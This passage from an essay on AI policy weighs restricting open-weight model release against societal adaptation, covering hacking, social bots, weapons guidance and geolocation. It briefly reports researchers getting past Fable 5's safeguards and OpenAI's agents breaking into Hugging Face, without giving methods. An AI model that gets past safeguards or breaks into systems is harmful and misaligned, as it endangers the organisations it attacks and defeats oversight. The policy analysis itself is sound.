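A few months can help defenders against hacking a lot. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders, much like Toner's "adaptation buffer". At the pace Claude Security's users managed in June, six months would be enough to repair as many flaws as Glasswing's partners had found by that month, though each new model finds more.

The Firefox experiment shows how defenders can waste that time. A fix protects people only after they install it, and until then attackers can use the published fix to find the flaw. Installing updates faster would therefore make the delay more useful. A hospital with old equipment that nobody can update benefits much less from a six-month delay than a browser maker does.

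Faster progress doesn't help defenders. If hacking abilities double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a downloadable model six months behind the leading model has about 40% of its ability. But a hospital still has only six months to prepare before anyone can download a model as capable as today's leader.

Limiting large language models now would do almost nothing to delay social bots, because open models are already good enough to run them. The fox8 network used the ChatGPT of early 2023, and open models passed that level long ago. A delay might matter again if a future model could persuade people far more effectively in long conversations, but platforms would have to use the time to prepare.

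Weapons fall between these two cases. The best closed models seem to write guidance software much better than the open models tested, so limiting them does deny weapons builders some help today. But armies and governments can't develop defences against drones, or close smuggling routes for parts, in six months. The delay helps most when it stops a group from ever finishing its software, as a ban in Yemen might have done before the group there built its offline toolkit.

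Open models barely lag behind closed ones at finding people. When Anthropic had models guess where Twitter users lived, the median error was 26 km for Kimi K3, 31 km for GLM-5.2 and 20 km for the best Claude model. A security service that wants to locate dissidents this way could switch to an open model and lose little accuracy.

### Restricting open release

The main argument for stopping dangerous models from becoming downloadable is that nobody can reverse the decision. When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks. Moonshot could not do the same for copies of Kimi K3 on other people's computers. A mistake about an open model therefore lasts as long as the model is useful to attackers.

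National rules would have trouble achieving this. The best open models are Chinese, and by Raschka's measure they are about three months ahead of the best American one. If the United States alone banned the release of such weights, attackers could still download the stronger Chinese models, while American users would lose theirs. An agreement with China could work better, but it would have to last as the cost of training falls. American policy is not moving that way. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' hacking abilities reportedly left out open models in August, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

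A ban would also hurt defenders and researchers. During the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the defence took real effort. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic whom The Next Web also quoted, called that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both arguments have merit, since a tool helps only defenders with the staff to use it.

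Other benefits have little to do with attacks. A hospital or bank can run an open model without sending confidential records to another company. Researchers can look inside it, change it and repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. Kapoor and colleagues add that open models spread decisions about acceptable behaviour among more people and may increase competition, though they found that the economic benefits had rarely been measured. A government order also cannot switch off the copies people already have, whereas the US order of June switched off Fable 5 for everyone in one evening.

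### Adapting instead

Bernardi and colleagues note that training models is getting cheaper. The computing for GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million at least in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Like Toner, Bernardi and colleagues doubt that limits tied to a fixed level of ability can last, because they would eventually have to cover small firms and even individuals.

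Bernardi and colleagues recommend more societal adaptation, which means reducing the harm from a capability without changing who has it. They divide adaptation into avoidance, which makes misuse harder or riskier to attempt; defence, which stops an attempt from succeeding; and remedy, which limits the damage afterwards. They call society's capacity to adapt "resilience". For an election, platforms could verify that accounts belong to people, publishers could label where material came from, and officials could investigate or, in an extreme case, rerun the vote. For a cyberattack on a power grid, the equivalents include better detection of intruders, AI-assisted defence and spare equipment. They offer these as illustrations and don't claim that each would work.

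They present adaptation as a complement to limits. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the marginal-risk framework, went further in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning efforts to keep powerful AI in few hands through measures such as licences or bans on open weights. They doubt governments could enforce it, because the knowledge is already widespread and costs keep falling. They also argue that it concentrates power and makes society fragile, because if everyone relies on a few companies to restrict a capability, one leak removes the protection. They prefer many overlapping defences close to where harm would occur, partly because a model often has too little information to determine a request's purpose.

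Kapoor and Narayanan seem to be right about social bots, since platforms control access to audiences. Their argument is less convincing for hacking, because Project Glasswing used restriction to build resilience. Their 2024 analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and in 2026 defenders had it partly because Anthropic held Mythos back.

Adaptation also shifts the burden from the model's users, who have to put up with wrong refusals, to every hospital, town council and small business that an attacker might choose, which all need stronger defences. Rich countries can subsidise some of this work. But adaptation assumes that the defending institutions are on the victims' side. Mali already required a court order for the kind of surveillance that Lakana 360 carries out, and the consultant designed the platform to get around that safeguard for the state's own intelligence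 service.
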